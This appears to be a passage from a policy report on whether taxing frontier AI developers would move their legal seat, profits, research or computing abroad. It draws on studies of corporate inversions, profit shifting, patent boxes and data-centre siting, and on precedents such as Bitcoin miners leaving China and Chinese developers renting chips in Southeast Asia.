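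Pfizer tried again with Allergan, a drug company based in Ireland. In April 2016 the Treasury issued further rules. One of them, according to the IRS text, disregards some of the shares that a foreign company has issued to buy other American companies. Allergan had grown through such purchases, so the rule made it count as smaller in the test and increased the stake attributed to Pfizer's shareholders. Pfizer abandoned the merger two days after the Treasury announced the rules.

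The Congressional Research Service (2017) considered the Treasury's rules an important factor in the decline of inversions. Companies still proposed at least 14 new inversions between September 2014 and January 2017, and had completed 11 of them by the end of 2016.

Blocking inversions also led some companies to sell themselves to foreign buyers. Of the six companies that dropped their inversion plans in 2014, three later did so. A takeover has a similar tax result, but the Congressional Budget Office considers it more likely to move economic activity out of the country, because Americans no longer control the company. The US government can forbid a foreign takeover on national security grounds, and would probably do so with a frontier AI developer. Without that power, a strict inversion rule could lead to a takeover that is worse for safety than the inversion it prevented.

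The 2017 reform weakened the motive to invert. It cut the federal rate from 35 to 21 per cent and largely ended the tax on bringing foreign profits home, the tax Voget studied. American parents now owe an annual minimum tax on many of their foreign profits instead. The reform also contained several provisions aimed at inversions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*. A developer with large foreign sales could still save some tax by inverting, but much less than Pfizer could have saved in 2016. A steep new American tax on worldwide profits would restore the motive.

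### Does the work follow the legal seat?

*Home-Country Effects of Corporate Inversions* (Marian, 2015) examined five companies that changed their tax residence and looked separately at where their managers, financing and operations went.

| Company | Move | What went with the legal seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shire | Britain to Ireland, 2008 | Nothing of substance |
| Wolseley | Britain to Switzerland, 2010 | Some operations moved, but not to Switzerland |
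| Nobel Biocare | Sweden to Switzerland, 2002 | Management moved, operations stayed |
| News Corporation | Australia to the United States, 2004 | Managers and operations had already moved |
| Tim Hortons | United States to Canada, 2009 | Nothing, because management had always been in Canada |

Where tax was the only motive, as at Shire and Wolseley, the management moved in name only, because holding board meetings abroad was enough. Nobel Biocare did move its management, but it already had a Swiss chief executive, three other Swiss board members and an important market in Switzerland. Marian describes a similar American case, the oil driller ENSCO, which announced in 2009 that most of its senior executives would move to England. Britain was already its largest market. Marian found no company whose managers followed the legal seat to a country where the company had no earlier ties.

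Five cases can't show how often something happens, and Marian accepts that the missing pattern may still occur. But other evidence is consistent with these cases. The Congressional Budget Office notes that many inverted companies kept their headquarters in the United States. Cooper Industries, a Texas manufacturer, moved its legal seat to Bermuda in 2002 and to Ireland in 2009 but kept its administrative headquarters in Texas. The law firm Davis Polk wrote in a memo on an earlier anti-inversion bill that senior managers in many of these deals kept working mainly in the United States.

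The more serious worry is that operations will move later. A company that merges with a foreign partner gains a second group of managers abroad, who may want the next laboratory near them. The Congressional Budget Office accepts that inversions by merger are more likely to affect operations than the purely legal kind that Congress stopped in 2004. Marian's article appeared only five to seven years after the Shire and Wolseley moves, which is too soon to rule out a gradual shift. Cooper spent ten years in Texas after its first move, which is evidence against a general rule that operations follow a company's change of nationality, but it was a manufacturer and not a research laboratory.

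In these cases, managers went where the company already had colleagues and customers. If a frontier developer's managers did drift abroad, London would be a likelier destination than Bermuda, because it already has a large AI research community. A levy might then shift some decisions to Britain over a decade, rather than send the laboratory to wherever tax is lowest.

An inversion therefore changes a company's legal nationality but mostly leaves its development where it was. An AI company that inverted would still have its laboratory in San Francisco, where American authorities could inspect it, sue the company or stop the work.

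### Tying nationality to the people who run the company

Senator Dick Durbin introduced the *Stop Corporate Inversions Act of 2026* on 11 February. According to his office's press release, *Durbin, Reed, Doggett Introduce Bill To Stop Tax-Dodging Corporate Inversion Schemes*, more than 35 American companies have inverted since 2004. The release doesn't give yearly figures, so it can't show whether inversions have largely stopped since the 2017 reform.

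The bill would replace the 60 and 80 per cent tests with two others, which the accounting firm EY sets out in *This Week in Tax Policy for February 16* (2026). A merged company would count as American if the American company's former shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also count as American, whoever owned it, if its managers ran it from the United States and it did significant business there. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986*, a summary of the bill, puts the threshold for significant business at 25 per cent of employees, pay, assets or income. The exception for a group with substantial business in its new country would remain.

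Under the first test, the $1 trillion developer would need a partner at least as large as itself. Under the second, even a partner that large wouldn't be enough while the developer's executives stayed in San Francisco. The bill would also apply to mergers completed since May 2014, so companies that inverted a decade ago could owe taxes they didn't expect. It seems unlikely to pass, since Congress has seen several versions in the past dozen years without passing one, and none of the bill's ten Senate sponsors is a Republican. The sponsors include Bernie Sanders, whose own bill on AI companies has a stricter inversion clause.

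Hines, who co-wrote the 2002 study, has opposed this approach. In 2011 Senate testimony quoted by Marian, Hines warned that management "would flee to other countries" if a country taxed companies according to where their managers work. This is the strongest reason to hesitate over the bill, because companies would move their management abroad instead of making a harmless move on paper. Marian expects management to stay in most cases, because skilled staff, investors and suppliers are hard to leave behind and managers may refuse to move their own homes.

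The little evidence available favours Marian. In Germany and France, a company's tax residence depends on where managers actually run it, while in Britain the location of board meetings could be enough. The study by Laamanen and colleagues found a net loss of 14 headquarters for Britain and one for Germany, and a net gain of two for France. If Hines's warning applied generally, Germany and France should have done worse than Britain. These totals are only suggestive, though, because they don't allow for how many multinationals each country had or how it taxed them.

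Neither section 7874 nor Durbin's bill affects a company that was never American. The founders of a new laboratory can incorporate its parent company in London or Singapore from the start, before it has valuable shares to exchange or models that would be taxed when moved abroad. A heavy American tax on worldwide profits would therefore influence where new developers incorporate sooner than it would make OpenAI or Anthropic reincorporate abroad. New developers that incorporated abroad could still hire their researchers in San Francisco.

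## When profits move abroad, do research and investment follow?

A technology group can cut its tax bill without changing its nationality by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country collect the income. This profit shifting does not require the group to move any research, although it can affect where the group invests.

### How a group moves its profits

A technology company earns most of its profit from intellectual property, such as code, patents and, for an AI developer, trained models. Whichever of its legal entities owns this property has a claim to the income, so the company can move the income abroad by transferring ownership to a foreign subsidiary.

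1. The parent company sells or licenses the foreign rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Alternatively, the subsidiary pays part of the cost of developing the next product and owns a share of it from the start.
2. Foreign customers pay the subsidiary.
3. The subsidiary pays the parent the agreed price for the rights and keeps the rest.

Suppose an AI developer has a foreign subsidiary, and its model earns 100 a year from foreign customers after running costs. The home country taxes profit at 21 per cent and the subsidiary's country at 5 per cent. If the parent collects the income, the group pays 21 in tax. If the subsidiary collects it and pays the parent 20 for the rights to the model, the parent owes 4.2 in tax and the subsidiary owes 4 on the remaining 80, a total of 8.2. An American group would save less, because the United States also taxes part of the group's foreign profits.

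The tax saving depends on the price of the rights. If tax inspectors raised it from 20 to 60, the group would owe 14.6 in tax. Most countries require companies in the same group to charge each other an arm's-length price, meaning the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. Inspectors can look up that price for a standard machine part, but the economist Nadine Riedel told the Tax Foundation that no such prices exist for intellectual property, and that research-intensive companies shift more profit. Frontier models are an extreme case, because developers hardly ever sell outsiders the full rights to their best model.

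Models also lose value quickly. A developer that sold its current models to a foreign subsidiary could owe a large tax on the gain. Instead, the subsidiary could help pay to develop the next generation. The subsidiary would still owe the parent something for existing know-how, but within a few years it could own most of the valuable foreign rights to the developer's models.

Google shifted profits abroad while keeping its main engineering centre in California. Reuters reported in January 2019 that the company had sent €19.9 billion through a Dutch subsidiary to Bermuda in 2017. Google later ended the arrangement.

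### How much profit moves

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimate that multinational companies shift to tax havens 36 per cent of the profits they earn outside the parent company's home country. American multinationals shift twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings.

The estimate is based on comparing foreign-owned companies with local ones. In several low-tax countries, the foreign-owned companies are about ten times as profitable. Better management is an unlikely cause, according to *The missing profits of nations*, the EU Tax Observatory's summary of the research. Outside the havens, multinationals' subsidiaries are less profitable than local companies, and local companies earn about the same in havens as elsewhere. The extra profit most plausibly comes from work done in other countries.

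Other researchers measure how strongly profits respond to tax, usually as a semi-elasticity, which is the percentage change in an outcome for each percentage-point change in tax. In *Multinationals' profit response to tax differentials*, Heckemeyer and Overesch (2017) combined 27 studies and estimated a semi-elasticity of about 0.8. At that rate, a subsidiary reporting €100 million in profit would report about €92 million if its tax rate rose by ten points relative to the rest of its group. They also found that groups shift profit mainly through internal prices and licences, and less through loans between their companies.

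*International Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Beer, de Mooij and Liu, 2020) puts the average response slightly higher, at about 1 per cent per percentage point. An earlier version estimated 1.5 per cent for the most recent year, which suggests that companies have become more responsive.

These responses look small beside the 36 per cent. Even with a 20-point gap in tax rates, a semi-elasticity of 0.8 implies that reported profit falls by only about 15 per cent. World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* contrasts the modest results from company data with those from macroeconomic research. They probably differ because company databases often lack accounts from haven subsidiaries, and because an average over all subsidiaries hides how much profit goes to a few places with very low tax rates.

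### How much investment and research move

Estimates for real activity look larger at first. *Taxation and Foreign Direct Investment* (Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen, 2003) reviewed 25 studies of how a country's tax rate affects investment from abroad. *FDI and Taxation* (Lars Feld and Jost Heckemeyer, 2011) reviewed a larger set.

Two American studies bear more directly on where companies work. *State Taxation and the Reallocation of Business Activity* (Xavier Giroud and Joshua Rauh, 2019) used census records to follow companies that operate in several states. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Daniel Wilson, 2009) examined how a state's tax credits for research affected research spending in that state and in others.

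| Study | What changes | What responds | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heckemeyer and Overesch | Tax gap within a group, by one percentage point | Profit a subsidiary reports | 0.8% |
| Beer and colleagues | Corporate tax rate, by one percentage point | Profit a company reports | About 1% |
| De Mooij and Ederveen | Host country's tax rate, by one percentage point | Foreign direct investment | 3.3% (mean) |
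| Feld and Heckemeyer | Host country's tax rate, by one percentage point | Foreign direct investment | About 2.5% (median) |
| Giroud and Rauh | A state's corporate tax | Jobs and business sites in the state | Elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Wilson | After-tax cost of research in a state, by 1 per cent | Research spending in the state | About 2.5% |

In every row, higher taxes or costs reduce the activity. The percentages refer to different totals, so they don't show that investment is three times as mobile as profit. Suppose a country's foreign-owned companies report profits of €100 billion and receive €20 billion of new investment a year. One more percentage point of tax would reduce reported profits by €0.8 billion at a semi-elasticity of 0.8, and investment by only €0.5 billion at a semi-elasticity of 2.5.

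The studies also measure taxes differently. Giroud and Rauh report an elasticity, which relates one percentage change to another, so it can't be compared directly with a response per percentage point. Wilson measures the after-tax cost of research, which a state's profit tax might barely change.

Foreign direct investment is also a poor measure of building and hiring, because it includes purchases of existing companies and profits left in foreign subsidiaries. A multinational that moves its patents and earnings into an Irish subsidiary can increase measured investment in Ireland without opening a laboratory there. Part of what looks like real activity responding to tax may therefore be profit shifting.

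*Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (Ferrari, Laffitte and colleagues, 2024) separates profits earned through real activity from paper profits booked in tax havens. It uses one model, estimated with national and company data, to measure how both respond to tax, which makes the two responses comparable. Paper profits were about three times as responsive as profits from real activity. This supports the view that companies move profits on paper more easily than they move work, but it doesn't show that work stays put whatever the tax.

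The American state studies give more reason for concern. Giroud and Rauh attribute about half of the effect they found to companies moving activity to other states. Responses were strongest in industries that can easily operate elsewhere. Wilson found that nearly all the research a state gained from its tax credit came from other states, so the national total barely rose. Wilson's estimate implies that a state levy raising the cost of research by 5 per cent would reduce research spending there by roughly 12 per cent in the long run.

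This is probably the most worrying evidence available about a California-only tax. It is less relevant to a federal tax, which a company can't escape by moving research to Texas. The companies in these studies also often had sites in several states already, so they could expand one and let another shrink. A frontier developer with most of its senior researchers in San Francisco has fewer sites ready to take on its research.

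### Patents moved more readily than laboratories

A patent box is a reduced tax rate on income from patents, and sometimes from copyrighted software. Many European countries introduced one hoping to attract research. Because a company can transfer a patent without moving the inventors, researchers can study separately how patent boxes affect where patents are held and where inventors work.

In *Patent Boxes Design, Patents Location, and Local R&D*, Annette Alstadsæter and colleagues (2018) followed the world's 2,000 largest corporate research spenders from 2000 to 2011. Patent boxes, which tax income from patents at a lower rate, attracted patents, especially valuable ones. But a bigger tax advantage tended to go with less inventive activity in the country. Rules requiring companies to develop the invention locally reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. In *Should There Be Lower Taxes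 on Patent Income?*, Fabian Gaessler, Bronwyn Hall and Dietmar Harhoff (2021) used European patent records and found that patent boxes had a small effect on transfers of patents between countries and no effect on the amount of invention.

These results come mostly from older patent boxes. In 2015 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to limit the reduced rate according to how much of the research a company does itself. This makes paper transfers less useful but gives companies that want the low rate a reason to move some researchers. Evidence from before 2015 may therefore understate what a patent box can attract now.

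Patent research also applies poorly to AI developers, because much of their value lies in model files and unpublished methods that they protect mainly through secrecy. They can assign the rights to these by private contract without the transfer appearing in any public register.

### What happened when a tax break in Puerto Rico ended

The best evidence that profits and investment are linked comes from Puerto Rico, an American territory. Under section 936 of the US tax code, companies owed almost no federal tax on profits they earned there. Drug companies and other manufacturers used this tax break heavily. NBER's *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit* describes how American companies had been able to transfer intellectual property to Puerto Rican subsidiaries tax-free and then pay them royalties. They could also bring the profits back to the mainland immediately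 without paying corporate income tax, while companies using other low-tax places could only postpone the tax. Congress repealed the break in 1996 and phased it out over ten years.

Suárez Serrato, in *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, found that companies affected by the repeal cut investment and jobs in the United States. Places where these companies had many sites also lost income and jobs, and house prices there fell relative to other places. If where companies reported profits had no bearing on where they invested, the repeal should have raised more tax without affecting mainland factories.

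This happened because profit shifting had made mainland investment cheaper. Suppose a company paid the federal rate of the time, 35 per cent, but could shift half the profit from a new American factory to an untaxed subsidiary. It would pay 17.5 per cent of the factory's total profit in tax. After the repeal it would pay 35 per cent, and a factory that had been barely worth building might no longer be worth it.

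Garrett and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens?*, found that the companies didn't respond by expanding their networks of havens. The companies' market value also fell, which suggests that investors saw no other haven as equally good.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is eliminating corporate tax havens such a good idea?* (2018), affected companies cut domestic investment by 38 per cent and domestic employment by a million jobs. The current abstract gives neither figure. In later results quoted by the Cato Institute, the companies cut global investment by 10 per cent and American employment by 6.7 per cent, and increased the foreign share of their investment by 12 per cent.

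Those figures don't show how much investment moved abroad. Suppose a company had invested 70 at home and 30 abroad. If the foreign share rose by 12 per cent of its earlier level, the company would afterwards invest about 60 at home and still about 30 abroad, so it would have shrunk at home without growing elsewhere. If the share rose by 12 percentage points, the company would invest about 52 at home and 38 abroad, so about 8 of the 18 lost at home would have relocated. The difference matters because AI work could come under another country's safety rules only if it relocated.

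The study implies that a government can't assume AI laboratories will stay just because laboratories stayed while companies were shifting profits abroad. They may have stayed partly because profit shifting kept the companies' taxes low. A high profit tax with every loophole closed, or backed by a global minimum tax, would be a harder test than technology companies have faced so far.

Today's tax rules weaken the comparison, however. Under full expensing, which lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment immediately, a profit tax does little to discourage a barely profitable data centre, even if the company can't shift the profits elsewhere. Manufacturers in the 1990s generally had to spread these deductions over several years. The Puerto Rico evidence is therefore more relevant to where a highly profitable developer locates its next big project than to how many chips it buys.

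### Clusters can bear tax until they tip

Companies often accept higher taxes to be near others in their industry. *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonisation* (Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman, 2004) explains when a government can tax that advantage. In its model, an industry's companies can move between two regions. Each company benefits from having the others nearby, because together they provide a larger market and cheaper supplies. Once the whole industry has gathered in one region, a company that left alone would lose these benefits.

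The region with the industry can therefore set a higher tax than its rival, up to the value of the location rent. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, its government sets its tax first, just low enough that the other government would gain nothing by undercutting it. Tax competition therefore need not push both rates towards zero.

The same model also gives reason for caution, as a small example can show. Suppose a laboratory's value rises evenly from 100 in a place with no other laboratories to 130 in a place with the whole industry. Suppose also that the foreign tax rate is 15 per cent and moving is free.

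| Share of the industry at home | Value of a laboratory at home | Value abroad | Highest home rate before leaving pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 130 | 100 | 35% |
| Two-thirds | 120 | 110 | 22% |
| Half | 115 | 115 | 15% |
| None | 100 | 130 | A subsidy of about 11% |

No laboratory leaves at a tax of 34 per cent, but at 36 per cent the first one gains by leaving. Each departure makes the next more attractive, so the whole industry eventually goes. Cutting the tax back to 34 per cent wouldn't bring anyone back, because the cluster is now abroad. The home country would have to pay the first laboratory about 11 per cent of its value to return.

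A safe levy can also become unsafe if some laboratories leave for unrelated reasons. At a tax of 30 per cent, all the laboratories stay as long as they are together. If a third of them leave because of a visa dispute or a power shortage, for example, the highest safe rate falls to 22 per cent and the others have a reason to follow. So few companies train frontier models that a single departure could remove a third of the industry. In practice, moving is expensive, which raises all the limits in the table and gives a government more room for error.

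Evidence from Switzerland supports the first half of the model. *Do Agglomeration Economies Reduce the Sensitivity of Firm Location to Tax Differentials?* (Marius Brülhart, Mario Jametti and Kurt Schmidheiny, 2012) examines where new companies started among Swiss municipalities with different tax rates. High taxes discouraged new companies on average, but the effect was half as large in strongly clustered industries as in industries with typical clustering. The study covers start-ups choosing between nearby towns, so it can't show the tipping point for an established industry choosing between countries.

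The model also fits AI imperfectly. In Baldwin and Krugman's version, the location rent comes from the cost of shipping goods and disappears when shipping is free. An AI developer can serve a customer on another continent at almost no extra cost, so San Francisco's advantage must come mostly from things the model leaves out, such as experienced researchers who can change employers without moving and investors who know the field.

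The advantage of being near other laboratories in San Francisco may not last. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, which would make human researchers a smaller part of the work. If the plan succeeds, being near other laboratories may matter less than being near cheap power and chips, and a smaller tax would then be enough to drive laboratories out of the city. A government would probably see this first in where new laboratories open, because they have no moving costs.

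### What AI developers owe now

A higher profit tax would cost OpenAI almost nothing today because the company is losing money. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, after a loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's operating losses were $8.78 billion in 2024 and $20.92 billion in 2025. The biggest reason is research and development, on which the company spent more than $19 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026).

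These losses will also reduce OpenAI's tax later. American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80 per cent of taxable income in a later year. The losses above add up to about $51 billion. Taxable losses differ from reported ones, but as a rough guide, suppose OpenAI could use the full amount and started earning $20 billion a year. It would pay tax on only $4 billion a year, which would cut its annual tax bill from $4.2 billion to $840 million, and the losses would last a little over three years.

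Anthropic is much closer to paying a profit tax. According to Dina, it had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but an adjusted operating profit of 15 per cent of revenue. Mowshowitz reports that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It also recorded a loss of about $80 billion, but this came from revaluing notes as its share price rose and may well not reduce its tax. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is already highly profitable, so a higher profit tax would cost it money immediately. The same tax would therefore start to affect the three competing developers at very different times.

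A tax that is years away can influence decisions now. Someone investing in OpenAI is paying for its profits in the 2030s, and a higher expected tax makes those profits worth less. The company also has a reason to decide early who will own its future models, because rights are easier to transfer before they become valuable. Profit shifting could therefore begin well before a profit tax raises much money.

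### Where OpenAI books its European sales

The clearest public evidence on how a frontier developer arranges its foreign business concerns OpenAI's Irish company. The Currency reports that this company began providing OpenAI's services directly to users in the European Union on 15 February 2024. Ireland taxes most company profits at 12.5 per cent, or 15 per cent for the largest groups, and American technology companies have often kept valuable rights there.

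OpenAI had not moved profits abroad by the end of 2024. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* list no intellectual property among the company's assets. The Irish company had an average of 17 employees that year, including directors. It sold to customers as an agent, and its American parent paid it its costs plus a margin. An affiliate paid this way earns a small, steady profit however well the product sells.

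Little of the money stayed in Ireland. At the end of the year, the company owed about €27 million in value-added tax, which corresponds to nearly €130 million of sales at a typical European rate of about 21 per cent. Its accumulated profit rose by only about €406,000 over the year.

This is the reverse of the usual haven arrangement, but a group that loses money at home has no reason to report profits abroad, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is unusually reluctant to avoid tax. If the Irish company had kept $1 billion of profit, Ireland would have taxed it, while in the United States the parent's losses could have offset it. The incentive reverses once OpenAI becomes profitable and has used up its past losses. In its British tax strategy, OpenAI commits to claiming tax incentives "in line with substantive business activities", but it would still have considerable freedom to choose which of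 its companies owns its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both hiring in Dublin. OpenAI plans to have 450 jobs in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles* reported that OpenAI's earlier round of hiring covered sales, engineering, user support, finance and legal work. Anthropic is adding jobs in sales, engineering and finance, which IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026) attributes to strong demand from European businesses. Some of the engineers may work on the models, but most of these are jobs a company needs near its customers.

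American tax law also gives developers a reason to keep research at home. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the cost of research done in the United States immediately, but they must spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years. A profitable developer that spent $15 billion on research in a year could deduct all of it immediately if the work were done in the United States, but only an average of $1 billion a year if it were done abroad. It could save tax by giving a Dublin subsidiary the foreign rights to its models, and save further tax by keeping its researchers in San Francisco.

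## Could the computing power, the models and the data be moved?

A developer could keep its researchers in San Francisco and its chips in Texas or Abu Dhabi, because engineers send a training job to a data centre over a network and can copy the finished model back as a file. The main limits on where the chips can be are electricity, the supply of chips and American export law.

### Where the machines are

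Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and the remaining 18 per cent in the rest of the world. These estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports by Epoch AI, a research group that follows the industry. Epoch relies on customs records, which are unusually informative here because plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips.

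The American share of new computing power has been rising, and it reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. The attraction of foreign sites had not reduced the American share by mid-2026.

One can infer little about who owns or uses a chip from its location. A chip in Malaysia can belong to a company in Singapore and be used by one in Shanghai. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also reports in *AI Chip Owners* that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

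The stock of machines is growing so fast that where today's machines are matters less than these shares suggest. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued for two years, today's machines would make up 9 per cent of the total. Sales have grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If total capacity grew at that pace, today's machines would make up 16 per cent after two years.

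Suppose the United States has 75 per cent of the world's capacity and a levy cuts its share of new capacity to 40 per cent. At the faster pace, its share of the total would fall to about 43 per cent in two years, even if no existing machines were moved. Cutting its share of new capacity that much would take a heavy levy, of about 20 extra percentage points if investment fell by 2.5 per cent for each point of tax, the typical estimate for foreign direct investment. That estimate is only a crude guide, because the studies behind it cover many industries and most American data centres have American owners.

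### Old machines stay, but the next site can go elsewhere

Companies are unlikely to move a working data centre. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Over a five-year life, $35 billion of equipment loses about $19 million of its value a day, whether or not it is running. The electricity tax in Representative Salinas's bill would come to $88 million a year for such a site, which is less than the equipment loses in five days. Dismantling thousands of racks, shipping them and getting them to work again would probably take months. A company with a powered, cooled building ready abroad would do better to fill it with new chips.

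Where developers will build their next sites is less settled. They can build very quickly if power is available. Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out its first Memphis site, in a disused appliance factory, with 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024. Larger sites take longer. Construction of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, the first machines arrived about a year later, and the builders planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in mid-2026. If Congress passed a levy in 2027, the levy would therefore mostly affect where machines run from about 2029.

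Long contracts delay the effect further. In June 2026, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. They cover capacity it will use years from now, so it has already chosen some of its next sites. Some of its computing also runs on Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs for its own cloud. Engineers have to adapt their software to these chips, so Anthropic could not move that work to a Brazilian data center with Nvidia chips without reworking the software.

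Companies look abroad most often for electricity, which local opposition is making harder to get in the United States. American voters backed limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 ballot measures on the subject up to November 2026 (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). But on 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). If a company already has to wait years for a grid connection in Virginia, a small tax could be enough to make it build abroad, but it would be misleading to call the tax the cause.

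A foreign site also needs chips from the same suppliers. In October 2025, Nvidia reported an expected order backlog of $500 billion for its two latest chip families, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Almost all AI computing power comes through a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. While chips are this scarce, each one delivered to Brazil means one fewer for Texas. A levy might change where development happens, but the worldwide supply of chips can't grow until the factories expand.

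A developer also cannot easily use chips from outside the American system. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The foreign sites and what they are for

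The largest foreign project with a frontier developer as a partner is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site inside a planned five-gigawatt campus. G42, an Emirati technology company, was to build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. The American and Emirati governments presented the campus as a base for serving people within about 2,000 miles, nearly half the world's population. Serving them means running finished models, which developers call inference, rather than training new ones.

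Other projects have similar purposes. Google announced a $15 billion data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, India, in October 2025. In Brazil, the best-known project is a data centre in the state of Ceará for TikTok, whose Chinese founding company, ByteDance, also develops AI models.

Companies have reasons unrelated to tax for building data centres abroad. Ina Fried of Axios, quoted by Bragg, points out that even companies that build in the United States need data centres elsewhere for reliability and fast responses, and because some countries require companies to process data locally. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that American AI companies need chip exports to allied countries to get enough data-centre capacity. Counting every foreign site as a sign of companies fleeing tax would therefore exaggerate the problem.

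Chips used for inference can often be used for training too, however, and a gigawatt site built to run models for customers in the Gulf is large enough for a serious training run. If an American compute tax applied only to training in the United States, a developer with such a site could avoid it fairly quickly by training in Abu Dhabi and serving more of its customers from Texas. This is the easiest way to move frontier training abroad, and it depends on how much foreign capacity a company already has when the tax takes effect.

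The Gulf has its own risks. In April 2026, Epoch thought that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the worldwide build-up.

### How fast Bitcoin miners left China

Bitcoin mining is the nearest precedent for an industry that depends on specialised chips leaving a country quickly. Miners run machines that make huge numbers of guesses to earn newly issued coins, and their main running cost is electricity. The Chinese government announced a crackdown in May 2021, and by late June the main mining provinces had ordered mines to close. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the Bitcoin network's computing power.

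| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The Bitcoin network's total computing power fell by more than a third in June 2021 and had recovered by about the end of the year. Within roughly six months, operators had moved much of the equipment, which drew several gigawatts, to new sites. Cambridge's figure of zero for China is doubtful, because it infers locations from internet addresses and miners who stayed had good reason to disguise theirs. The later figure of 21 per cent suggests that many had carried on in secret.

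This is evidence that specialised chips can cross borders quickly when their owners have no legal use for them at home. But it applies poorly to frontier training. A mining machine works alone, needs only an ordinary internet connection and can run in a shipping container beside a power station. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, with fast cabling, heavy cooling and one very large power supply. So miners could spread out over many small sites with spare electricity, while a frontier developer has to find or build a few enormous ones.

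The pressure on Chinese miners was also much greater than any tax under discussion would create. They had to ship their machines, sell them or break the law, whereas a developer facing a 10 per cent compute tax can pay it. But mining does support one part of the opponents' case. The United States more than doubled its share of mining in four months because it had cheap power and ready investors, and the industry did not return to its old distribution.

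### How Chinese developers used Southeast Asia

Chinese AI companies are a closer comparison, because they were training language models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but for four years it left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

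Data centres in Southeast Asia met the demand. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides Chinese customers with computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that American officials suspect the company of also diverting chips to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for roughly $100 million, for use by a Shanghai AI company.

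The same newspaper reported on one such project, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in their luggage. Each drive held 80 terabytes of training data, for a total of 4.8 petabytes. Sending that much data over a 10-gigabit connection would have taken about six weeks. The engineers planned to train their model on about 300 rented servers at a data centre there and carry the results home.

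This case is a better guide to frontier training than Bitcoin is. Chinese developers used machines abroad while their companies and nearly all their staff stayed in China, and an American developer could do the same to avoid a compute tax. But the Chinese developers could not legally buy the chips they wanted at home, so they had a much stronger motive than a developer facing a tax of a few per cent. Their known foreign clusters were also small. A few thousand chips would be enough for useful research, but the largest American sites have hundreds of thousands.

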